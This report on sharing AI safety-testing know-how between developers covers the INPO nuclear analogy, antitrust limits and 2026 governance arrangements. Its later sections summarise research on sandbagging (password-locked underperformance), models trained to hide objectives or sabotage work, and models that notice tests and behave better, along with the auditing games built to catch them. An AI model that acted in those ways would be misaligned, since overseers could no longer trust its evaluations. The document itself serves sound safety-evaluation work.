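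If competition between developers ended, for instance if they all belonged to one public body, the danger from attackers would not change. Some embarrassment would also remain, because managers would still have to answer to politicians, courts and the public. Developers would still need contracts that protect patients, customers or outside experts, but could drop many of those that protect trade secrets. Testers could then share elicitation methods without worrying about a rival's products, and their main concern would be who else might see the methods.

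### What happens to the predictions

Secrecy does not affect all five predictions about safety testers in the same way.

| Prediction | Effect of secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness spreads faster than competence | Survives | Companies have an extra reason to announce a test but withhold the details |
| 2. Know-how passes more easily between similar teams than between departments | Fails for elicitation; may hold for marking and faults in tests | The rivals best able to use a method are often those a company most wants to keep it from |
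| 3. Newcomers kept from the real work do not learn it | Survives | Secrecy limits what a visitor may see and do |
| 4. A few brokers do much of the carrying | Weakens | Contracts restrict both evaluators and testers who change employer |
| 5. Standards drift apart without contact | Survives | Secrecy reduces contact, though published tests may slow the drift |

The second prediction is wrong about where elicitation know-how will go, because product staff at the company that invented a method can walk over and ask about it, while a rival's testers may never see it. Brown and Duguid may still be right about who could learn the method most easily.

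## Setting up a standing exchange within the law

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their second round of cross-testing from scratch, and the deal fell through at the contract stage. A standing exchange avoids this by settling in advance who may visit, what they may see and how they may use it. The American nuclear power industry set one up in 1979, after an accident that better contact between plants might have prevented.

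### Reviewers from other plants

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

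The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company running a commercial reactor in the United States joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some members are INPO staff, and others do the same jobs as the people they review but at other companies' plants, so a control room supervisor may spend days watching supervisors at another company. The reviewers observe shifts, repairs and training, ask people why they work as they do, and compare what they see with INPO's written objectives. They discuss the problems they find with the plant's staff and then brief the chief executive. The next team checks whether the company has fixed those problems.

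INPO also borrows employees from its members, usually for a year or two, and circulates reports on faults and near-accidents. The exchange therefore includes both documents and shared work, which Wenger thought learning needs. The visiting reviewers already know the job, although they don't run the host's reactor, and they take what they have seen back to their own plants.

### Why companies complied

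*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO put pressure on its members. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them. INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the grades from the public. But at a yearly meeting, its president told the assembled chief executives which companies had done well and which badly. Those whose companies had done badly heard this in front of the people whose opinion they cared about most.

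The companies also faced financial pressure, because their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Since 1975, federal law has made every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any American plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor, so each owner has a financial interest in how well the others run theirs.

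Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president left within months. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to close plants.

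### The safety record

American plants improved a great deal in the following decades. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation. By the early 1990s it had between one and two, and by the 2000s it had none in most years. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 per cent from the early 2000s.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every company joined, so there are no plants outside the exchange to compare with. Over the same period, the regulator tightened its rules, companies replaced unreliable equipment, and owners closed some of the worst plants. INPO's reviewers also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the ignored warning, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel liner about a centimetre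 thick. Both INPO and federal inspectors had visited while the hole was growing.

### Were the utilities really rivals?

One objection is that the utilities had little to lose by helping one another. When they founded INPO, most had a local monopoly and charged prices set by state regulators.

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. Safety did not get worse after the transfers, and it may have improved on some measures. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found in 2012 that opening the markets and bringing reactors under fewer owners raised the reactors'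 output by about 10 per cent, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

So competition did not seriously harm nuclear safety, and INPO kept its members throughout. But Hausman measured safety, not how freely operators shared what they knew. An owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stops, so it has a reason to run the reactor carefully whether or not other operators help.

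Power plants also compete less intensely than AI developers do. Electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from. If a company helps a rival avoid a two-week shutdown, the rival's reactor adds perhaps 1 per cent to the supply in a large regional market during those weeks, which hardly lowers the price. A developer that helps a rival build a better coding agent may lose customers to it directly. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging for sharing know-how with little commercial value, such as how to mark borderline answers, but offers little evidence about elicitation. INPO's two-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI developers.

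### What AI developers already exchange

The nearest equivalent among AI developers is an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning both attempts to break into or manipulate a model and the people behind them; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to operate by itself.

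In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged all three, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer questions that both scientists and attackers might ask. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum.

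Most of this is information, and some of it is useful on its own. A tester who receives a jailbreak can try it on her own model the same afternoon and tell from the answer whether it worked. The evaluation datasets and guidance documents are less complete without the discussions behind them.

Practitioners also have some contact with one another. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers to be told about jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that its narrow scope helps bring together teams working on the same risk at different companies. Those teams may learn a good deal from one another. But the Forum has not described testers running a test side by side or visiting another company to watch one, and it gives no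 figures for how often the teams meet. It says the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

The agreement would probably allow more shared work than this. Members may use what they receive to improve evaluations and red teaming, but only to find and reduce safety risks. That limit suits jailbreaks and marking guides better than elicitation techniques, for which it would be hard to enforce.

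### Plans for standards and audits

Two other arrangements took shape in late 2026, and neither is mainly meant for teaching.

| Arrangement | Companies | What it involves | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Exchange of vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | In operation; no announced result from the trial with non-members |
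| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing and incident reports; certification of auditors | Planned; no announced launch |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, board oversight | Signed; first deadline on 31 December |

The idea for the Standards Authority came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed a body that would test the most powerful models before release, funded mostly by the industry so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI,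 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The companies modelled the new authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It can fine or expel a broker, and it answers to a federal agency. Nobody has said what the new authority could do to a developer that ignored its standards. Without a regulator behind it, the new authority could be able to criticise a developer but not force it to change, as was the case with INPO and Peach Bottom before 1987.

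Whether the authority would do any testing matters more for spreading know-how. If its staff tested every member's models, as Hassabis proposed, they would soon know more than anyone else about the differences between developers. Testers on loan from the companies could learn from them and take that knowledge home, as INPO's borrowed staff do. But the plans reported in September mention only writing standards and certifying auditors. Standards could make developers' reports look more alike without making their testers any better, though the testers who met to draft them would have to explain to one another how they judge difficult cases.

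The White House accord has more definite dates but less detail about testing. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary standards that include independent audits. On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed that by the end of the month each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses the date faces no penalty. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence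 Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no legal powers.

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if its auditor doesn't know how to elicit a model's abilities. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will find few with much experience, so some may hire the same ones. Sharing auditors would be awkward if they were careless with secrets, but they would see several companies' methods, like the outside evaluators who already carry some tests between developers.

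### What antitrust law forbids

Regular contact between competitors worries lawyers, especially in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Exchanges of information usually fall under this rule. A customer who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, so companies tend to be careful even when they think they would win.

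A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its members' agreement not to compete on price before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this defence because the law rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and competitors may not decide otherwise.

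Cooperation on safety can also hide an agreement to do less. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to research pollution controls together and share their patents. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay installing the controls, since none had to fear that another would move first. The companies settled without admitting this. The government objected to the alleged agreement on when to use the results, not to the sharing of research itself.

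For AI developers, the equivalent distinction is between sharing a test and agreeing what to do about the results. A promise to slow down limits when a company can release its model, while learning a test from a rival does not. No court has ruled on such cases, so the ratings below are a judgement based on these principles.

| What the companies do | Does it limit what anyone sells? | Likely antitrust risk |
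|---|---|---|
| Mark the same answers and compare their reasons | No | Low |
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | No | Low |
| Run a test together on a model nobody has released | No, but it may reveal when the model is coming | Moderate; an open-weight model avoids this |
| Adopt a common test, with each company deciding what to do about its score | Not directly | Low, unless the test shuts out smaller companies |
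| Promise not to release a model until it passes | Yes | High |
| Agree to slow development | Yes | High |

### The dispute of 2026

The public argument was mostly about the last row of the table, although it affected all the rows above. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Amodei suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

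Claims Journal reported that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. By then, the Forum's members had been exchanging information without one for more than a year. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In a precedent from computer security, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

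The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Even without a court case, the law may therefore have led companies to favour narrow, well-defined items such as jailbreaks over open-ended conversations between testers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the lawyers ruled out.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill to remove this doubt. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Claims Journal's source said in September that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, though the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim. The exemption seems to cover sharing information but not agreeing to slow down.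 It would probably cover tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but might not cover tests of whether a model flatters or manipulates its users unless the companies could connect them to loss of control.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, seeking to represent all such customers in the country (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money. The outcome will depend largely on whether the court regards a series of public statements as an agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption.

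This lawsuit is about slowing down, so it doesn't suggest that sharing tests is illegal, but it could still discourage sharing. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs' lawyers may ask for records of other meetings between the companies, and a tester's careless remark about delaying a release would look much worse in court than it did at the time.

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the administration objected that they wanted protection from competitors. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley as saying there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption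 to collaborate. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose a structure for the companies to keep talking about safety.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views on whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities need special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. One cited the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another feared that a statute would soon be out of date. But most saw some use in guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which can tell a company in advance whether they would object to a particular plan. Whether testers may compare methods is an easier question, so the experts' doubts about an exemption are a weak argument against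 an exchange of tests.

The best argument for an exemption is that subscribers could still sue over an exchange even if the Justice Department wrote that it had no plans to challenge it. Only Congress can prevent those suits. But subscribers would have little to sue over if the exchange were limited to test methods, since it would be hard to show that customers paid more or got less because two companies graded the same answers. Developers could reasonably start such an exchange now, with legal advice, and ask the Department for a letter before attempting anything broader. They should not have to wait for the government decision that an agreement to slow development would need.

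### Who may join

INPO took in every operator because an accident at the worst plant would harm them all. The same reasoning favours admitting any developer whose models could do serious harm, including those with weak tests. None of the three existing arrangements is that broad. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but didn't sign the accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but don't belong to the Forum. Chinese developers belong to neither, and a bill that protects companies when they discuss theft by Chinese rivals is unlikely to attract them.

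A closed group also carries more legal risk. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with their own supporters, who voted to keep a rival's plastic pipes out of the association's widely used safety code. The Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. Developers that write a common test could face a similar complaint if smaller competitors had no say in it and customers came to treat it as a requirement.

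Open membership can also discourage sharing. In Stein's model, a company becomes less willing to pass on a well-developed idea as more of its competitors hear it. An exchange could share marking guides and faults in test environments with everyone, while pairs of companies that trust each other share elicitation methods privately. Publishing the entry rules and basing fees on company size would make it harder to accuse the founders of keeping others out.

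### What they exchange and who attends

The Forum warns that companies with a vague mandate can flood one another with useless material and still fail to inform the people who most need it. A new exchange could begin with two or three tests that members already run, using answers from released or open-weight models. Members would discuss how they graded the answers, which transcripts misled them and what they had tried before the score stopped rising. They would not discuss release dates, prices, customers or plans for future models.

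The people who run the tests should attend, not their managers, who are also more likely to know and mention when a product is coming out. Testers who also work on improving products are a harder case, because they may be the best at elicitation but also the most able to use what they learn against the host. They could attend the sessions on marking but not those on elicitation.

Having lawyers present makes it legally safer to talk but may make people less frank. A tester might not admit to having misread a model for weeks while a rival's lawyer takes notes. As a compromise, lawyers could approve the agenda, brief the testers on what to avoid and attend only when the discussion turns to common standards.

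An exchange could also use visits like INPO's. Two testers from other developers could join an independent leader for a week at the host company, watch its team test a model already on sale and grade some of the model's answers themselves. Ideally, the same reviewers would return for the next model, because they would notice what had changed. Each company would do without a good tester for several weeks a year, and it may be tempted to send whoever is least busy instead.

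### Who keeps the records

Keeping an agenda, an attendance list and copies of what the companies exchanged at each meeting protects the participants. If someone later accuses them of agreeing to delay their models, these records would help show that they had discussed something else. An independent host is better suited to keep the records than any member, and companies are less likely to suspect it of exploiting them.

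Detailed notes about mistakes are riskier, because people stop admitting mistakes that may reach a regulator, a court or the press. INPO gave its reports on plant events to the federal regulator on condition that they stayed confidential. A public interest group sued for them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them secret, since companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information. The Forum similarly advises that taking part in an exchange should not by itself trigger a duty to report to the authorities.

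That protection keeps the public from seeing how bad the problems are or whether anyone fixed them. The host could publish a yearly account, without naming companies, of which tests the members had worked on, how closely they agreed and what kinds of error they had found. But the host should not promise to destroy its records, because a company has to keep documents that may be relevant to a lawsuit, and four of the most likely members are already defendants in one.

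## Checking whether the practice has moved

A developer can list a rival's test in its reports but run it quite differently. Instructors who name the same teaching method can also teach quite differently. Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond named methods*, analysed 114 hours of video from 30 physics and astronomy instructors who said they used one of four well-known methods. They grouped the instructors by how they moved between activities in class and found five types of teaching, ranging from lectures broken up by clicker questions to long stretches of group work. The name of the method did not predict the type. The nine Peer Instruction courses fell into three types, and one type included courses from all four methods. Three instructors filmed lectures but used their method only in other parts of the course, so a method's name may be slightly more informative than these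 results suggest.

To find out whether a safety test has moved to another team, a developer can check whether that team still runs it a year later, has kept its important features, can adapt it to a new model, and gets the results a skilled team would get.

### Is the team still running the test a year later?

About a third of the American physicists who had tried a new teaching method by 2008 no longer used any such method, so a successful first run of a test is weak evidence that the practice has moved. An AI developer usually produces several new models in a year, and the receiving team should have run the test on each of them early enough for the result to affect the release.

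People who keep using a method may also get worse at it. In *Employing Evidence-Based Practices for Children with Autism in Elementary Schools*, observers used a checklist of 10 to 21 steps for each practice to record which ones teachers carried out. Coached teachers carried out an average of 86 per cent of the steps, but only 68 per cent at later checks. Coaches filled in many of the checklists, so these figures may be too high.

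One follow-up check may not be enough. *Is implementation science a science?* cites a study that tracked 5,331 American schools for five years after they first met the standard for a programme on pupils' behaviour. The schools followed four patterns, so a single check could easily give the wrong idea of where a school was heading. A developer would do better to repeat the check every few models.

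Outsiders can only partly check whether a practice has moved. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of the nine AI providers it examined documented substantial re-evaluation when they released a major new version. But nothing public tied those results to the model customers were using. Some providers let customers call a model by a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind the name can change after the test. The test record should therefore identify the exact version, ideally with a digital fingerprint of the model's files that a trusted outsider could compare with the version being sold.

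### Does it keep the features that matter?

Fidelity is how closely a method, as used, keeps the features that make it work. Instructors' accounts of their own teaching are often inaccurate, so Bukola, Sundstrom and colleagues (2025) used video to assess fidelity in *Multi-institutional assessment of Peer Instruction implementation and impacts*. Seven instructors at six American institutions each filmed three consecutive classes. The researchers sorted every moment into one of ten activities, which fell into three groups. In interactive activities, students think about a question or discuss it. In "vicarious interactive" ones, one student asks or answers while the others follow. The third group is mostly lecturing. Two researchers independently coded the same video to check their agreement (0.88, where 1 is perfect), and one of them coded the other 20.

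The researchers also compared students' scores on a physics test before and after the course. The average gain ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. Of the two instructors with the largest gains, one spent the least time of all seven on non-interactive activities such as lecturing, and the other spent the most. Both mixed the other two kinds of activity, while their colleagues mainly used one. With so few instructors this could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Still, time spent lecturing, an obvious measure of fidelity, may have little to do with how much students learn.

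Bukola, Sundstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring fidelity of implementation of named active learning methods in physics*, did something similar for 18 instructors and three other methods. They first listed each method's critical components, the features an instructor must include to be using the method. Then they compared the instructors with a model course for each method, usually taught where the method was developed. The instructors spent about as much time on the critical components as the model courses did, but arranged them differently, for example in a few long activities instead of many short ones. They found no clear link between fidelity and learning. Most of the instructors did education research or followed it closely, so a more typical group might have strayed further from the model courses.

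Published descriptions of SCALE-UP include students presenting their answers to the class, but nobody did this in the model SCALE-UP course. Because inventors don't always follow their own instructions, safety testers should compare a receiving team's work with a record of what the originating team does, as well as with the originating team's written method.

| In the classroom studies | Equivalent for a safety test |
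|---|---|
| Video of three consecutive classes | Complete logs and transcripts from three consecutive runs, including failed attempts |
| Time spent on each activity | Time spent reading transcripts, changing prompts and discussing doubtful answers |
| Two observers code the same video | Two people outside the team code the same logs |
| A model course | The same record from the originating team |
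| Students' scores before and after | Planted flaws found before and after |

*MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a convenient format for the summary. Each card records the configuration a team ran, the scores and the decision that followed. Teams also fill in cards for unsuccessful attempts, which would show a newcomer how much searching a good result took. Public reports are a poor substitute. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that none described elicitation in detail. The paper suggests that an outside body could verify the elicitation and publicly vouch for it, so the developer would not have to publish its methods.

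The two companies also have to decide which features matter. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it through a task, may be one of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the result was about 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure was very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found that the scaffold's effect on safety scores varied between benchmarks. A receiving team may be able to use its own scaffold for some tests but not others, and can find out by changing only the scaffold and rerunning the test.

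Fixsen (2025), in *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, says that any measure of fidelity should correlate with results at 0.70 or higher. The classroom measures haven't met this demanding standard. For a safety test, meeting it would mean that teams whose logs look more like the originating team's also find more of what they are looking for. Until someone shows this, a high fidelity score is weak evidence of skill.

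### Can it adapt the test to a new model?

Fixsen opposes adapting a method to suit the people who use it. Safety testers have less choice, because the model they test keeps changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to adapt Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, because models could often tell that Petri's conversations were tests, and a model that notices may behave better than usual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute built a new scaffold and asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real use. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. Models also remarked less often that they were being tested when the institute tested whether they would sabotage research. The institute kept Petri's purpose, changed a part that no longer worked and checked that the change helped, which is good evidence that its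 staff understood the test.

A developer could set a rival's team a similar problem using a model whose real ability it knows. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made such models to study sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test). They trained a model to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Suppose such a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks with the password and 35 per cent without it. A team that reruns its old prompts will report about 35 per cent, while one that notices something odd in the transcripts and changes its approach may get closer to 60.

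This check could be too hard to be fair. Taylor and colleagues found that clever prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training the model on a single correct answer did. The organiser should either allow such training or choose a model with a milder weakness, such as stopping when its first approach fails.

### Does it find what a skilled team finds?

Blind trials are the strongest check because, unlike in an ordinary test, the organiser knows which flaws the testers should find. The organiser plants flaws in a model, doesn't tell the testers what they are, and counts how many they find. Rival developers can run these trials with open-weight models.

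Anthropic ran a trial of this kind in 2025, which it called an auditing game. It trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked teams of researchers to identify the objective. Some flaws may be too hard for anyone to find, so a receiving team's result is most informative when compared with the originating team's result on the same flaws. A single hidden objective is also a poor measure of how much better one team is than another, because each team either finds it or doesn't.

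Another limitation, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, is that people can't replay the game once they know the answer. The company therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would do on other models.

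Later trials had mixed results. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The team gave the three harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the testers. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they identified both sandbagging models but still accused the harmless ones. Random guessing would have been slightly more accurate on average. Without the harmless models, the testers would have finished with a perfect score, so a blind trial needs decoys.

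*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. Sam Bowman, who does similar work before Anthropic releases a model, sorted all five correctly within two hours. He had help from an automated auditor, which had produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. On its own, the auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the right transcripts for the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

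The largest trial, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), had the most discouraging results. In it, 25 people examined records of AI safety experiments, some of which a researcher had deliberately spoiled. They had AI assistance and 90 minutes for each record. Over 104 audits, they fully identified a planted flaw in 17 per cent of the cases where they could have done so. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were never identified, even partly. If flaws are this hard to find, a skilled team and a weak one may get almost the same score, so an organiser should first try the flaws out on experienced testers and include some easier ones.

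None of these trials compared a team before and after it learned from another team. They show how to build a blind trial, but they don't yet show whether documents or joint work improve the results.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose an independent organiser trains 40 hidden flaws into open-weight models. The team that invented the test finds 30 of them and the receiving team finds 12, a gap of 18. The receiving team then reads the inventors' documents and looks for a new set of 40. Next, it works with the inventors for some weeks before looking for a third set.

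| Receiving team | Flaws found out of 40 | Gain since the start (95% range) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | – | – |
| After reading documents | 16 | 4 (−4 to 12) | 4 ÷ 18 = 22% |
| After joint work | 27 | 15 (7 to 23) | 15 ÷ 18 = 83% |

The ranges allow for luck in how many flaws a team finds. If a team has a chance p of finding each of n flaws, the number it finds has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For 12 out of 40, this is √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.9 flaws, and for 16 out of 40 it is about 3.1. The standard error of the difference between the two is √(2.9² + 3.1²), or about 4.2, and the 95 per cent range extends about twice that far on either side of the difference.

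The team may therefore have learned nothing from the documents, but the total gain after joint work is too large to put down to luck. The percentages in the last column are uncertain by roughly 40 points in either direction, partly because the gap of 18 is an estimate. The organiser would need about 350 flaws in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 30 to 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that finding one flaw doesn't make another easier to find. If several flaws tend to be found together, the ranges should be wider.

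The receiving team could make a large gain without the inventors' help, through practice or a better AI assistant. The AI explanation is plausible because the best model that Shenoy and colleagues tried fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws without human help, though the trial was too small to be sure that it was better than people. The organiser therefore needs a control group, a similar team with the same time and AI tools but no contact with the inventors. If that team went from 12 flaws to 18, the documents and joint work would account for only nine of the receiving team's 15 extra flaws, or half the original gap. With only one team in each group, the difference could also come from the people in them, so it would be better to recruit several teams and choose at random which ones get help.

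Each round needs fresh flaws because a team that has seen the answers may remember them. The new flaws must also be about as hard to find as the old ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. But an automated investigator's success with these models depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, so matching the behaviours alone would not make two sets equally hard. The organiser could prepare all 120 flaws in advance and divide them into three sets at random. Since AuditBench is public, its models are better for practice than for the trial.

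The originating team should search the last set too, so that the organiser can compare the teams flaw by flaw. Suppose it finds 30 flaws again, and the receiving team finds 25 of those plus two that the originating team missed. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares only the flaws that one team found and the other missed, which here means five for the originating team and two for the receiving team. If the teams were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45 per cent of the time. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that the receiving team is still behind, but it is too small to prove that the two are equal.

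The two extra flaws are valuable in themselves. In the trial by Shenoy and colleagues, combining two people's audits raised the average score for identifying flaws from about 22 to 34 per cent, with half marks for partial answers. A receiving team that finds different flaws may therefore be more useful than one that finds exactly the same ones as the inventors.

Between trials, a developer can plant an occasional flaw in ordinary work. *rTaste* (2026) checked its AI auditors this way, by inserting one known defect into a copy of a real experiment. A test team's manager could do the same with a transcript or a test computer, as long as she removes the result from the real record afterwards.

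### Signs of failure

Some failures are visible without a trial, such as two companies using the same name for a test but different settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases. Companies with mismatched settings should go back to sorting what they can write down and exchange the missing settings. That takes much less effort than another visit and may be all they need.

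A test may also depend on one person. Bowman's success shows that Anthropic had someone who could catch the saboteurs, but not how many of his colleagues could have done it. A manager can find out by asking someone else to run the test while the expert is on holiday. If the result is much worse, the team should repeat the shared work, this time among its own members. The expert could sit beside a colleague while she leads the next run and judges each transcript first.

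Better testing won't help if nobody acts on the scores. The test record should show what the managers decided after each run and whether the score affected the decision. If it never does, the testers and managers should add to the written method, before the next run, which result would make the company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. Managers who can't name any result that would change their plans probably adopted the test to look responsible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that developers publish in advance which results would lead them to act, as an indication and not a strict rule. Each company should decide on these results separately, since a joint promise to delay a release could break antitrust law.

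Finally, a team may keep using a test that no longer suits current models. Every new model may solve nearly all the tasks, or the transcripts may be full of models' remarks about being tested. The test is still tempting to keep because its scores look tidy in a report and are easy to compare with last year's. The companies then need to choose a channel again, because the receiving team needs different help. It already knows how to run the old test, so its testers should now work with the inventors on designing the next one.
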